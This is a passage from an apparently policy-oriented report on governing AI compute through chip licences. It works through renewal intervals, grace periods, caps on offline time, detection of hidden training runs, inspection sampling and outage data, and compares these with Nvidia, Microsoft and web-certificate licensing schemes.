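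When the chips reconnect, their counters show how much work they did but not what it was for, so the owner could claim that the chips had been answering customers' queries. A regulator that accepted this explanation each time would never stop the run, so it also needs to cap total offline time. With a cap of 45 days per chip in any 12 months, 100,000 chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP offline in a year.

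The cap holds only if the regulator shortens licences as a chip approaches it. If a chip that has already spent almost 45 days offline receives another 30-day licence, it can disconnect again and bring its total to nearly 75 days, which raises the figure for the cluster to 2.6 × 10²⁶. A chip with five days left under the cap should therefore get a licence of no more than five days.

The regulator must also count all the chips an operator can use. When one cluster reaches its cap, the operator can move the saved weights to another cluster and continue there. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips, taken offline in turn, can do as much work in total as one cluster of 100,000, though they take longer.

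Banks face a similar problem with customers who split a large payment into amounts too small to report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that authorities can detect this splitting, and suggests similar audits of organisations that may be hiding purchases of AI hardware. The equivalent for offline windows is to add up the days and operations across outages instead of judging each outage on its own.

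Shavit considers a cheater who reports one long training run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. He would require developers to generate the starting weights of every run from a known random-number formula and a short starting value, so that an inspector can check that a supposedly new run began from scratch. This rule would need some provision for developers who legitimately continue training an existing model.

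### When the regulator believes a false report

Every limit that contains R and P holds only if the next report reveals the violation. If a cheater makes a chip report less work than it did, or a different kind of work, and the regulator believes the report, the chip keeps receiving licences. The run then has no time limit, and shortening L doesn't help because the chip still renews its licence on time.

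More detailed reports make some lies harder to tell. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Software can collect them once a second without measurably slowing the chip. Such readings have identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguises them, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

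To rely on readings from the chip, the regulator must also trust hardware that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues instead propose a power meter on the data centre's supply cable. When many chips train one model, they alternate between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. The researchers' software searches the meter's readings for this cycle, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

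The researchers then tested eight ways to disguise the cycle. The only effective one was to vary greatly how much work the chips did between exchanges. Against one version, the software flagged 95% of runs within three hours and all of them within six. Against a harder version, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the meter ran. Like random reports, the meter usually detects a violation quickly but has no maximum detection time.

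In a small training experiment, the harder disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a cheater who used 10²⁶ FLOP on a disguised run would get a model that an honest developer could train with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A meter of this kind could raise an alarm within a few hours, instead of the day it takes to get a report, even if the chips' own reports were false. It would not shorten L, so the chips could still run on licences they already held. Kimpson and colleagues tested detection only on simulated power data, and they warn that some legitimate work has a similar cycle. An alarm therefore justifies an inspection better than an automatic refusal.

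### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Shavit doubts that remote reports would hold back a determined state, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. But most such attacks leave physical damage, so he proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and collect a record of the snapshots it had saved. The developer would have to provide evidence of the training run that produced each snapshot.

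Inspectors don't need to find every chip in a forbidden run, because one is enough. Shavit calculates how many they must examine for a 90% chance of finding one. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP:

1. At peak speed, the run takes 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, it needs at least 314 chips, or 0.31% of the owner's stock.
2. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, at random. The chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 95%.
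3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of providing evidence.
4. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.997 multiplied by itself n times. It falls to 10% after about 770 inspections, or roughly 64 a month.

Larger runs involve more chips and are easier to catch:

| Size of the forbidden run | Fewest H100s that could finish it in a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
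|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 19 | 13,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 |

These numbers are conservative in one respect, because they are based on chips training at peak speed. At 40% of peak, the same run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough instead of 771.

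A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to include one of those chips, but the run goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run 100 times as long. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely. The method also covers time spent offline, because chips can store the record of their snapshots themselves.

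Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would raise the requirement to about 470 inspectors if Shavit's other assumptions stayed the same.

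The scheme depends on methods that didn't exist when Shavit wrote, in particular a secure and efficient way to prove that a developer's account of a training run is genuine. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because the firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

Sampling is also much slower than the timers. Shavit's figures are for catching a run within 30 days of its end, so a run that took a year could go undetected for 13 months. The figures also apply only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. To catch a run before it finishes, he suggests that inspectors take samples continuously and aim to catch it at a fraction of its final size. For an owner of 100,000 chips, aiming to catch runs at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ would raise the number of inspections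 from about 60 a year to 771.

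## How long a disconnection must honest operators be allowed?

Shortening licence lifetimes to give cheaters less time also gives honest operators less time to get through an outage. If a regulator renews licences weekly, cutting their lifetime from 30 days to 10 cuts the grace period from 23 days to three, because L = r + G. Whether three days is enough depends on how often data centres lose contact with the outside world, how long they take to restore it, and how much work stops when a chip locks.

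### How often data centres lose contact

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from Facebook. Meza (2018) analysed 18 months of failures at the company's edge nodes, the points where its data centres join its backbone network and the internet. Each node has at least three fibre links and counts as failed only when all of them are down. The median node failed about once every 1,710 hours, or five times a year. Average recovery time was 10 hours or less for half of the nodes and 71 hours or less for 90%, but 608 hours (more than 25 days) for the slowest. Nodes in Australia, all in big cities, recovered in two hours on average, while those in Africa took 22 hours, partly because they rely on undersea cables.

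Cables are cut more often than sites lose their connections. *ARROW* (Zhong, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2021) examined 600 failure tickets from Facebook's network and found an average of 16 fibre cuts a month. Half of the cuts lasted more than nine hours and a tenth lasted more than a day. Facebook's sites have several fibres between them, so a cut reduced capacity but left other routes open. An operator with only one fibre would be offline until somebody repaired it.

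*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) has newer figures on 122 computing outages that became public in 2025. Operators resolved 55% of them within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year running, partly because more outages involved damaged fibre and undersea cables. G can't be set directly from these figures, because they include software faults and cyberattacks as well as lost connections, and large failures are more likely to make the news.

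### Choosing a grace period from outage lengths

A regulator can start by deciding how often it is willing to lock out an honest site. If a site has n outages a year and a share q of them end within the grace period, the site will be locked out about n × (1 − q) times a year. The table assumes five outages a year, the figure for the median Facebook node, and treats each node's average recovery time as the length of a single outage.

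| Share of outages covered | Grace period needed | Lockouts at one site | Lockouts a year across 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 5 every two years | 2,500 |
| 90% | 71 hours | 1 every two years | 500 |
| 99% | Between 3 and 25 days | 1 every 20 years | 50 |

The range in the last row is wide because few nodes were that slow. Meza fitted a curve to the recovery times, which gives 102 hours for the 99th percentile but only 107 hours for the slowest node, which took 608. The curve describes typical nodes well but is unreliable for the rare long outages that determine G. Averages also don't show the worst outage at each node, so a regulator would need records of individual outages before relying on a figure like 102 hours.

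The table is also slightly pessimistic, because an outage doesn't start using up the grace period until a renewal is due. With weekly renewal, this can give an operator up to seven extra days offline.

### Outages that last for weeks

Ships' anchors, earthquakes and other hazards cut undersea cables regularly. Gulf News' *Red Sea cable cuts* cites an industry count of 150 to 200 incidents a year. Repairs can be slow:

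- Pakistan's link to the SEA-ME-WE 5 cable was out for ten days, according to Tanner, in *SEA-ME-WE 5 connectivity to Pakistan restored after latest failure*.
- A fault on the West Africa Cable System on 29 October 2026 took 18 days to fix, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs*.
- Of four cables damaged in the Red Sea in September 2025, three took five months to repair, and the fourth was still out of service when TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters* appeared. Three cables damaged there in 2024 had taken six months.

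Users were not necessarily offline for that long. The 2025 Red Sea cuts disrupted internet access in parts of Asia and the Middle East, but Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic. Its service slowed but continued, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) reported. A licence is a small file, so a slow connection is enough to renew it.

A place can lose nearly all contact if it has few internet routes or if its government closes them. Most of the examples below come from two reviews of internet traffic by the network company Cloudflare, *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (Cloudflare, 2026) and *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026).

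| Disruption | Cause | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucia's Karib Cable, June 2026 | Fibre cut | 20 hours |
| Cuba, 16–17 March 2026 | Collapse of the power grid | 30 hours |
| Republic of Congo, March 2026 | Shutdown during an election, with no official explanation | 60 hours |
| Republic of Congo, January 2026 | Undersea cable fault | 63 hours |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Government shutdown during an election | 4 days until partial restoration, 13 until full |
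| Tonga, January–February 2022 | Volcanic eruption that broke the only international cable | 38 days |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | Government shutdown during a war | 88 days |

A three-day grace period would have covered the first four disruptions, and a 23-day period would have covered all but the last two. These figures describe whole countries or large providers, and in some cases part of the traffic still got through. A data centre with its own satellite link might have stayed in contact throughout.

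Covering an 88-day shutdown would require an 88-day grace period. At the training speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A grace period that long would also let a government that wanted to hide a training run cut off its own country and use the blackout as an excuse.

A better option is to deliver licences another way. Petrie suggested satellite links and hand-carried storage devices as backups, and either would let chips renew their licences long before anyone had repaired the cable. G would then need to cover only the time to notice the failure, switch to the backup and, in the worst case, send a courier. A week might be enough for a site that had tested this procedure, though that figure is a judgement, not a measurement.

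War can also damage the data centre itself. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and at the end of April the company said its cloud region there still couldn't reliably support customers, according to Ohlsen. Chips that survive such an attack may have been switched off for longer than their licences last, and would then need new licences before they could do any work.

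### One locked chip can stop thousands

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning every chip must finish its share of a step before any can start the next. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, notes that a single GPU failure can therefore interrupt the whole job. The software then has to find a replacement, reconnect the chips and reload the last saved copy of the model.

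Small risks add up quickly when one locked chip can stop a whole job. Suppose a job uses 16,384 chips, and each renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing by mistake. Without a grace period, each failure stops the job. Daily renewal over 90 days means 16,384 × 90 = 1.47 million renewals, so the operator should expect about 1.5 false stops. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,474,560, or 77%. With three monthly renewals, it is about 5%.

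| Renewals in 90 days | Expected false stops, 16,384 chips | Chance of at least one | Chance with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (monthly) | 0.05 | 5% | 26% |
| 13 (weekly) | 0.2 | 19% | 73% |
| 90 (daily) | 1.5 | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,160 (hourly) | 35 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A 77% chance of a false stop would add little to the interruptions that large jobs already have. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours. At that rate, a 90-day run would have about 700, and daily license renewal would add one or two. Licensing would double the number only if about one renewal in 2,100 failed.

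Newer clusters are more reliable per chip but much larger. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 16,384-chip job with eight GPUs per server would have about 420 interruptions in 90 days, 40% fewer than at the Llama 3 rate. For 100,000 GPUs, however, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such clusters, cites an estimate that even if each network link between a chip and its switch lasted five years on average, the first of 100,000 links would fail within half an hour.

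At that size, restarting is the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took up to 10 minutes, which left only eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training on different data. If a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. A chip that locked by mistake would cause similarly limited disruption.

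Operators can also keep standby chips ready to replace failed ones, as long as the standbys have their own valid licences. Good recovery software can limit the training time lost to disruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a ByteDance system that detected more than 44,000 failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, yet spent 97% of the time on effective training.

### What retries can and can't fix

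Even a short grace period removes most of the false stops in the table, because a chip that fails to renew can try again. If each attempt independently fails one time in a thousand, far more often than assumed above, three attempts in a row fail one time in a billion. With three attempts allowed for each daily renewal, the chance of even one false stop across 16,384 chips over 90 days would be about 0.15%.

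Retrying won't fix some faults, such as an error in the regulator's record of a chip's number, but a grace period of a few days gives staff time to correct the record. If they can't, they can replace the chip at a convenient moment, such as just after the software has saved the model. Most hardware failures don't allow this kind of planning because they come without warning.

A licence server failure is different because it affects every chip at once. If the server is down for two days, no chip can renew its licence, however often it tries. Standby chips and separate training groups don't help, because they need licences from the same server. Only a grace period longer than the failure keeps the cluster running. A cluster of 100,000 chips that locked for a day would lose 2.4 million chip-hours, worth $4.8 million if a chip-hour costs $2.

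The regulator's own systems could be down for weeks. Donnellan and colleagues list several severe outages from 2025. A ransomware attack stopped the British retailer Marks & Spencer from selling online for 46 days, and another shut down Jaguar's factories for five weeks. A battery fire at a South Korean government facility disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed data. If a regulator had only one place to sign licences, a similar event could outlast a 23-day grace period and lock every chip the regulator had licensed. With a second signing site that had separate systems and staff, G would need to cover only the time to switch sites rather than the time to recover fully.

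Operators have reason to ask for proof of such arrangements. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 65% of data-centre operators included connectivity in their risk assessments, but only 39% included systemic risks from third parties. A licence server would add another third party that could stop the whole site.

### When an expiry date stopped working systems

Expiry dates and signature checks have already caused large outages without any attack. On 12 August 2008, many customers of VMware, which makes software for running several virtual computers on one machine, couldn't start their virtual machines. The company had left an expiry date from a test version in a public release. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, so the fault affected only customers who restarted theirs that day.

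On 6 December 2018, tens of millions of people on the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for most of a day because a certificate, a signed file with an expiry date, had run out in network software supplied by Ericsson. A longer certificate lifetime would only have postponed the failure. A grace period is useful only if someone notices the missed renewal when the period begins, so a chip or its management software should alert the operator at once.

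A mistake in signing can do the same damage before anything expires. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de internet addresses, replaced one of its signing keys and began producing invalid signatures. Ohlsen reports that computers that checked the signatures then rejected every .de address, and that websites were unreachable until late that evening. A regulator will also have to replace its keys from time to time. If it made the same mistake, chips would reject their new licences but could keep working on the old ones, provided the old licences had enough time left and the chips didn't discard them before checking the replacements.

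Microsoft's plans for the Xbox One show how customers may react to a very short limit. In June 2013, the company announced that the console would have to check in online every 24 hours or stop playing games. Players with unreliable connections would have been locked out through no fault of their own. Customers objected, and Microsoft dropped the requirement within two weeks, before the console went on sale.

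### Renewing early and spreading out renewals

Operators can most easily guard against a failed renewal by trying to renew long before the licence expires. With a 30-day licence, an operator who first tries on day 20 instead of day 29 has 10 days to fix a problem instead of one. Renewing early gives a cheater no extra time if the new licence replaces the old one.

Chips that burn a fuse for every licence can't renew so early. With 100 spare bits, they can renew only every 18 days on average, so a 30-day licence leaves at most 12 days of grace. With 50 bits, the interval rises to 36 days, and a licence would have to last at least 43 days to include a week of grace.

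Spreading renewals over time prevents every chip from contacting the server at once. If 100,000 chips renewed over an hour, the server would need to sign about 28 licences a second, rather than all 100,000 in the same second. Spreading renewals also lets an operator renew a few standby chips first, so that a faulty batch of licences shows up on them before it reaches the rest of the cluster.

Spreading renewals too widely, though, makes a synchronous job more vulnerable to short server failures. Suppose 16,384 chips each renew once a day at evenly spaced times, so that one is due about every five seconds. With no grace period, even a ten-second server failure would lock at least one chip and stop the job. If all the chips renewed together, a one-hour failure at a random time would have only about a 1-in-24 chance of coinciding with the renewal.

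A grace period covers short server failures, but the spacing of renewals across chips still matters in long ones. In the example with weekly renewal and 23 days of grace, if a cluster's renewals were spread across the week, some chips would be due to renew just as the server failed. They would lock after 23 days and stop the job, although others could run for up to 30. If the whole cluster had renewed within the same hour, the job would last between 23 and 30 days, depending on when the server failed. It therefore makes sense to renew the chips in one job within about an hour of each other, and to renew different clusters on different days.

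Each chip should also wait a random time before retrying, and wait longer after each failure. During the DENIC failure, requests for .de addresses rose worldwide because computers couldn't store the failed answers and kept resending their requests. Thousands of locked or nearly locked chips could overload a recovering licence server in the same way.

### Sites with no outside connection

Air-gapped and classified sites can't renew licences over a network. In Petrie's firmware design, the owner can request licences by device number, and somebody can then carry the files in. If each file were one kilobyte, licences for 100,000 chips would fit in 100 megabytes.

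A chip's device number never changes, so after the first request the owner could renew its licence without taking any new data out of the site. This is useful at a classified facility, where outgoing data could contain secrets. New data would have to leave the site if the chips used random challenges, or if the regulator demanded attestations that the chips had used their earlier licences. If the chips had secure clocks, expiry dates could limit the stockpiling of licences without any outgoing data.

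Licences delivered by hand must last longer. If someone brings licences every 30 days and a delivery might be 10 days late, each licence must last 40 days. Leaving several licences on the chip at each visit reduces the number of trips, but each spare adds another 40 days to the longest time the chip can run without a new delivery.

A local relay server inside the site could also hold a batch of licences and issue them to the chips, much as a company can run its own licence server for Nvidia's virtual-GPU software. Each licence could last only a day or two, but the site could keep running until the batch was used up. The regulator's real limit on disconnection would therefore be the time between refills plus any allowance for delay. The short licences would mainly protect against theft, because a chip taken away from the relay would soon lock.

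The relay could instead sign licences itself, which would save the regulator from preparing one for every chip and every day. But an owner who extracted the relay's key could then license the chips indefinitely. The regulator could limit this risk by authorising the key only until a fixed date and having the chips check that date. The last licence would have to expire on the same day, or it might outlast the authorisation. At a connected site, a relay would also keep chips running through an internet outage, but the relay itself would need a backup.

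On-site audits could replace some of the electronic checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, writes in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that the Act would allow periodic audits as one way to confirm where chips are, which would accommodate air-gapped data centres. In a scheme that only requires reports, the time between audits becomes the reporting interval R, and no licence lifetime is needed. If the chips need licences, the auditors could bring the new licences with them. Petrie suggests that inspectors who find chips missing could tell the regulator to stop licensing those chips.

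| Arrangement | Example | Longest run without new permission |
|---|---|---|
| Licences carried in by hand | A delivery every 30 days, up to 10 days late | 40 days |
| Local relay with a batch of dated licences | A refill every 30 days, up to 10 days late | 40 days for the site; a day or two for a chip removed from it |
| Licences brought by auditors | A visit every 91 days, up to 14 days late | 105 days |

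A 105-day licence would allow 100,000 H100s to perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the usual training speed, but 1,000 of them only 3.6 × 10²⁴. Quarterly audits may therefore suit small classified sites better than large ones. A large site could still have 105-day licences if each licence also limited the number of operations. An allowance worth 10 days of full-speed training would let the chips do lighter work for the whole period, but would limit 100,000 of them to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the next visit.

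## What intervals do today's licensing and monitoring systems use?

Data-centre operators already run software that reports on their chips every minute, and some use licences that expire within a day. The companies that sell these products had to choose intervals much as a regulator would, and they publish most of those intervals. Nvidia's products are the closest comparison because they run on the chips that a regulator would want to control.

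### Reporting every minute costs little

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence in 2026 as a free monitoring service to help owners and tenants of its data-centre GPUs find failing parts and idle chips. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends temperature, power draw, utilisation and error readings to Nvidia's cloud. The agent is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings, and Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can see what it collects.

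The default intervals appear in Nvidia's *Configuration*, a guide for the people who install the agent:

| What the agent sends | Default interval | Range the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory of the server | 1 hour | 5 minutes or more |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or more |

Nvidia doesn't explain these choices, but an overheating chip needs attention within minutes, whereas firmware rarely changes from one day to the next.

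The agent should use less than 1% of a server's processor time and less than 500 megabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The load on the receiving end is also manageable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server has 12,500 servers, which would send about 208 health reports a second. Attesting every chip once a day would add about one message a second, and attesting every five minutes would add 333.

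Cost is therefore no reason to make the reporting interval longer than a day. But a much shorter interval helps little if people still take days to respond. With two days of tolerated silence and a four-day review, cutting R from a day to a minute moves the regulator's decision on a silent chip only from day 7 to day 6.

The agent handles outages in a way that suits an engineer better than a regulator. It retries a failed report up to three times and keeps readings on the server for 24 hours, but by default each report covers only the previous minute. After a six-hour outage, Nvidia's copy would probably be missing six hours of readings that the server still held. A regulator could avoid such gaps by requiring a running total, or by requiring each report to cover at least the longest time allowed between reports. If that were two days, 24 hours of storage would be too little.

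The agent has an offline mode for servers without a network connection. It records for a set period and writes the results to files that someone can collect in person. The files are in ordinary text formats that anyone can edit, so a regulator would want the chip to sign the data first.

### Why a voluntary agent provides weak evidence

The operator can turn off the Fleet Intelligence agent's attestation, send health data once a day instead of once a minute, leave out particular readings or stop the agent altogether. It can also unenrol a server, which Nvidia recommends when a customer retires a machine or has trouble logging in. A server may therefore stop reporting for an innocent reason, and nobody is required to explain why it stopped.

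Selective enrolment is a bigger problem. An operator could enrol 90,000 of its chips and use the other 10,000 for a forbidden training run, and the reports from the 90,000 would all be accurate. A mandatory scheme would start from a register of every chip that must report, so the regulator would know which ones had not reported.

The attestations are harder to fake than the other data because the chip signs them. They contain measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which an Nvidia service compares with the expected values. A pass confirms that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but doesn't show what the chip has been computing. The utilisation and power readings would be more informative about the chip's workload, but they pass through an open-source agent on the operator's server, and the operator could modify the agent to send false readings.

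The service offers attestation only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older H100 but does not attest it, although the H100 can produce attestations.

### One-day licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software has both a renewal interval and a grace period. A virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts, renews it while running, and returns it when it shuts down. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives a default licence lifetime of one day, which customers can set between ten minutes and seven days.

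The administrator sets the renewal interval as a percentage of the licence's lifetime. In an example from Nvidia, the licence lasts a day and the setting is 20%, so the machine tries to renew every 4.8 hours (r). If the connection has failed, 19.2 hours (G) remain to restore it before the licence expires. At the same percentage, a 30-day chip licence would renew every six days and have 24 days of grace, close to the seven and 23 days in the earlier examples.

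In a sample log from the user guide, a machine that couldn't reach the server retried about every 13 seconds and got its licence after 71 seconds. If 100,000 chips retried at that rate after an outage, they would send roughly 7,700 requests a second, so a large cluster would need the longer, random waits described earlier.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep licences short. If a virtual machine's power is cut, it can't return its licence, and the server counts the licence as in use until it expires. Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025) describes customers who run out of licences this way because each licence stays checked out for seven days. It recommends a shorter licence lifetime. A regulator wouldn't have this problem, since an AI chip's licence works only on that chip.

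An administrator can also release licences by hand, but only up to 10% of the customer's licences per day. Nvidia doesn't give a reason for the cap. Without the cap, a customer might release the licence of a machine that was still running and use it on another, so that two machines ran on one licence.

### The grace period at start-up

A virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes. After that, the software limits its display to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. CUDA stops working after 24 hours, so the administrator has a day to correct a wrong server address.

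On an AI chip, the same 20-minute allowance could be a serious loophole. Nvidia counts it from when the machine starts, so restarting appears to reset the count. A cheater could save a model's weights, restart and resume training. Even if each restart used up ten of the 20 minutes, the chips could train for nearly half the time without a licence. Petrie's security blocks avoid this because their balance is zero when the chip powers on.

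Nvidia uses different limits for the version of its software meant for AI and other heavy computation. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a machine that never obtains a licence drops to an idle level of performance after 20 minutes. A licensed machine that loses contact with Nvidia's cloud licence service keeps full capability for seven days.

That seven-day period is the nearest existing equivalent to an offline grace period for AI chips. Nvidia doesn't say whether the period begins when contact is lost or when the current licence expires. Its sample output shows a licence that expires the next day, so the longest a disconnected machine can run is between seven and eight days. Under the guide for virtual desktops and workstations, the period is only one day. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but stopping a long computation usually harms a customer more than slowing down a desktop.

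### Local servers and licence files

Customers who don't want their machines to contact Nvidia at all can run a licence server in their own data centre and load it with a file of licences that they download separately. In the current version of the system, the file is valid for up to three years from the download. Nvidia says the server's dashboard starts showing alerts 90 days before the file expires. These alerts should help prevent a forgotten expiry like the one that cut off O2's customers.

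This is the local relay from the previous section. Each virtual machine may have to renew within a day, but the customer can run the whole site for three years without new permission from Nvidia. If an AI regulator used the same arrangement, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the three years between refills.

A customer can link up to nine local servers so that another takes over if the main one fails. If only two are linked and one fails, the other is a single point of failure until someone repairs the first.

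Nvidia also sells licences as files for individual machines, which suits air-gapped sites. Each file names the machine's network address, which software can change on a virtual machine, unlike the chip number in Petrie's licences. The file remains valid without renewal until the customer's purchase runs out, but by default it expires if nobody installs it within a year. Nvidia added this deadline to prevent misuse of unused files. A similar deadline would limit how long an owner could stockpile licences for AI chips.

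Each virtual machine on Nvidia's licensing system needs a token, a small file that specifies which licence server to use. Tokens were valid for 30 days in the first version of the current system, but Nvidia extended this to six months and then to 12 years. Administrators copy tokens into the templates from which they create new machines, so when a token expired they had to replace it in every template. The extension does little to weaken Nvidia's control, because a machine with a valid token still has to obtain a licence. A regulator could likewise put a chip's connection settings in a long-lived file and make only the licences short-lived.

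All these licences rely on the customer's clocks to measure time. The ten-minute limit on clock differences is less than 1% of a one-day licence. But a customer who runs a local server controls both clocks and could set them both back without failing this check.

### Windows renews weekly but allows half a year

Microsoft allows much longer absences. An organisation with many Windows computers can activate them through its own server, called a Key Management Service (KMS) host. Microsoft's *Plan for volume activation* explains that each computer then doesn't have to contact Microsoft. According to Microsoft, activation lasts 180 days and computers try to renew it every seven days. This leaves a grace period of 173 days after the first missed renewal, during which a laptop can be away from the office network and still work.

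If a renewal fails, the computer monitors its network connection for 15 minutes for a change that might make another attempt worthwhile. After that, it continues to retry at regular intervals, according to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation*. A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *KMS host key status* gives the interval as two hours. A computer left on throughout the grace period would therefore make about 2,000 attempts before its activation expired.

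A 180-day licence would be far too long for a large AI cluster. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. By comparison, if a Windows computer never reconnects, Microsoft risks losing only the fee for one copy.

Windows activation also shows that a reporting schedule doesn't work if a device can't distinguish the real server from a fake one. A KMS host will not activate desktop computers until at least 25 have contacted it, which makes a stolen company key less useful to a home user. Software pirates get around this with programs that imitate a KMS host and approve every request. An AI chip that checks for the regulator's signature should reject such an imitation.

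GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* describes a local licence server whose licences last 21 days by default, though customers can choose any period from seven to 54 days. The default falls between Nvidia's one day and Microsoft's 180.

### Why web certificates are getting shorter

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. If a thief steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, but the browser has to check for the revocation. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when this check got no answer, because otherwise a failure at the issuer would make working websites unreachable. A thief who controls the victim's connection can exploit this by blocking the check, but can't block the expiry date, because it is part of the certificate.

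In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates, then 398 days, in stages. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. DigiCert, a large issuer, explains the 47 days as the sum of a 31-day month, half a 30-day month and one spare day. A site that renews every 31 days will then have a 16-day grace period.

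Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, offers even shorter certificates, which last 160 hours, or just under seven days. All its users have been able to get them since January 2026, and they do without revocation because they expire so soon. An operator who renews halfway through has 80 hours to fix a failed renewal. Such short lifetimes are practical only with automatic renewal, so Let's Encrypt makes them optional. The Forum's schedule likewise gives website owners several years to automate.

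An AI regulator can't count on cancelling a licence either, so it would have to rely on short-lived licences, and it could announce reductions in their lifetimes years ahead. But an AI chip must check its own licence inside a building that its owner controls, whereas a website can't ignore its certificate's expiry date, because the visitor's browser checks it against the visitor's clock.

### How the settings compare

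The last column shows how much computation 100,000 H100s could perform during one licence if a regulator adopted the same lifetime. Fleet Intelligence is not in the table because it only reports and never locks a chip.

| System | Renewal interval, r | Grace period, G | Licence lifetime, L | FLOP in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia virtual GPU, 20% example | 4.8 hours | 19.2 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
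| Let's Encrypt short certificate, renewed halfway | 80 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Nvidia virtual GPU for computation, cloud service | Not stated | 7 days | 7 to 8 days | 2.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GE local licence server | Not stated | Not stated | 21 days | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Web certificate, 2029 maximum | 31 days | 16 days | 47 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Windows through a KMS host | 7 days | 173 days | 180 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
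| Nvidia local server's licence file | Customer decides | Rest of the 3 years | 3 years | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

The renewal intervals are the most useful part of this table for a regulator because they show that machines can routinely renew automatically every few hours or days. The grace periods are less useful because software companies and regulators face different risks. A company that locks out a paying customer by mistake may lose that customer, while a few weeks of unpaid use cost it little, and it can bill for them later. A regulator can't recover the computation once somebody has used it to train a model.

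These systems also guard against customers rather than states that want computation. A customer who wants to avoid a fee has no reason to spend more than the fee on getting around the licence check. For some uses, Nvidia relies on the customer's contract instead of enforcing its licences technically, and its status command shows the product as licensed although no server has issued a licence. Customers with a local server can also change the seven-day grace period themselves, which the signature on an AI chip's licence would prevent.

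## What should happen when a chip misses its deadline?

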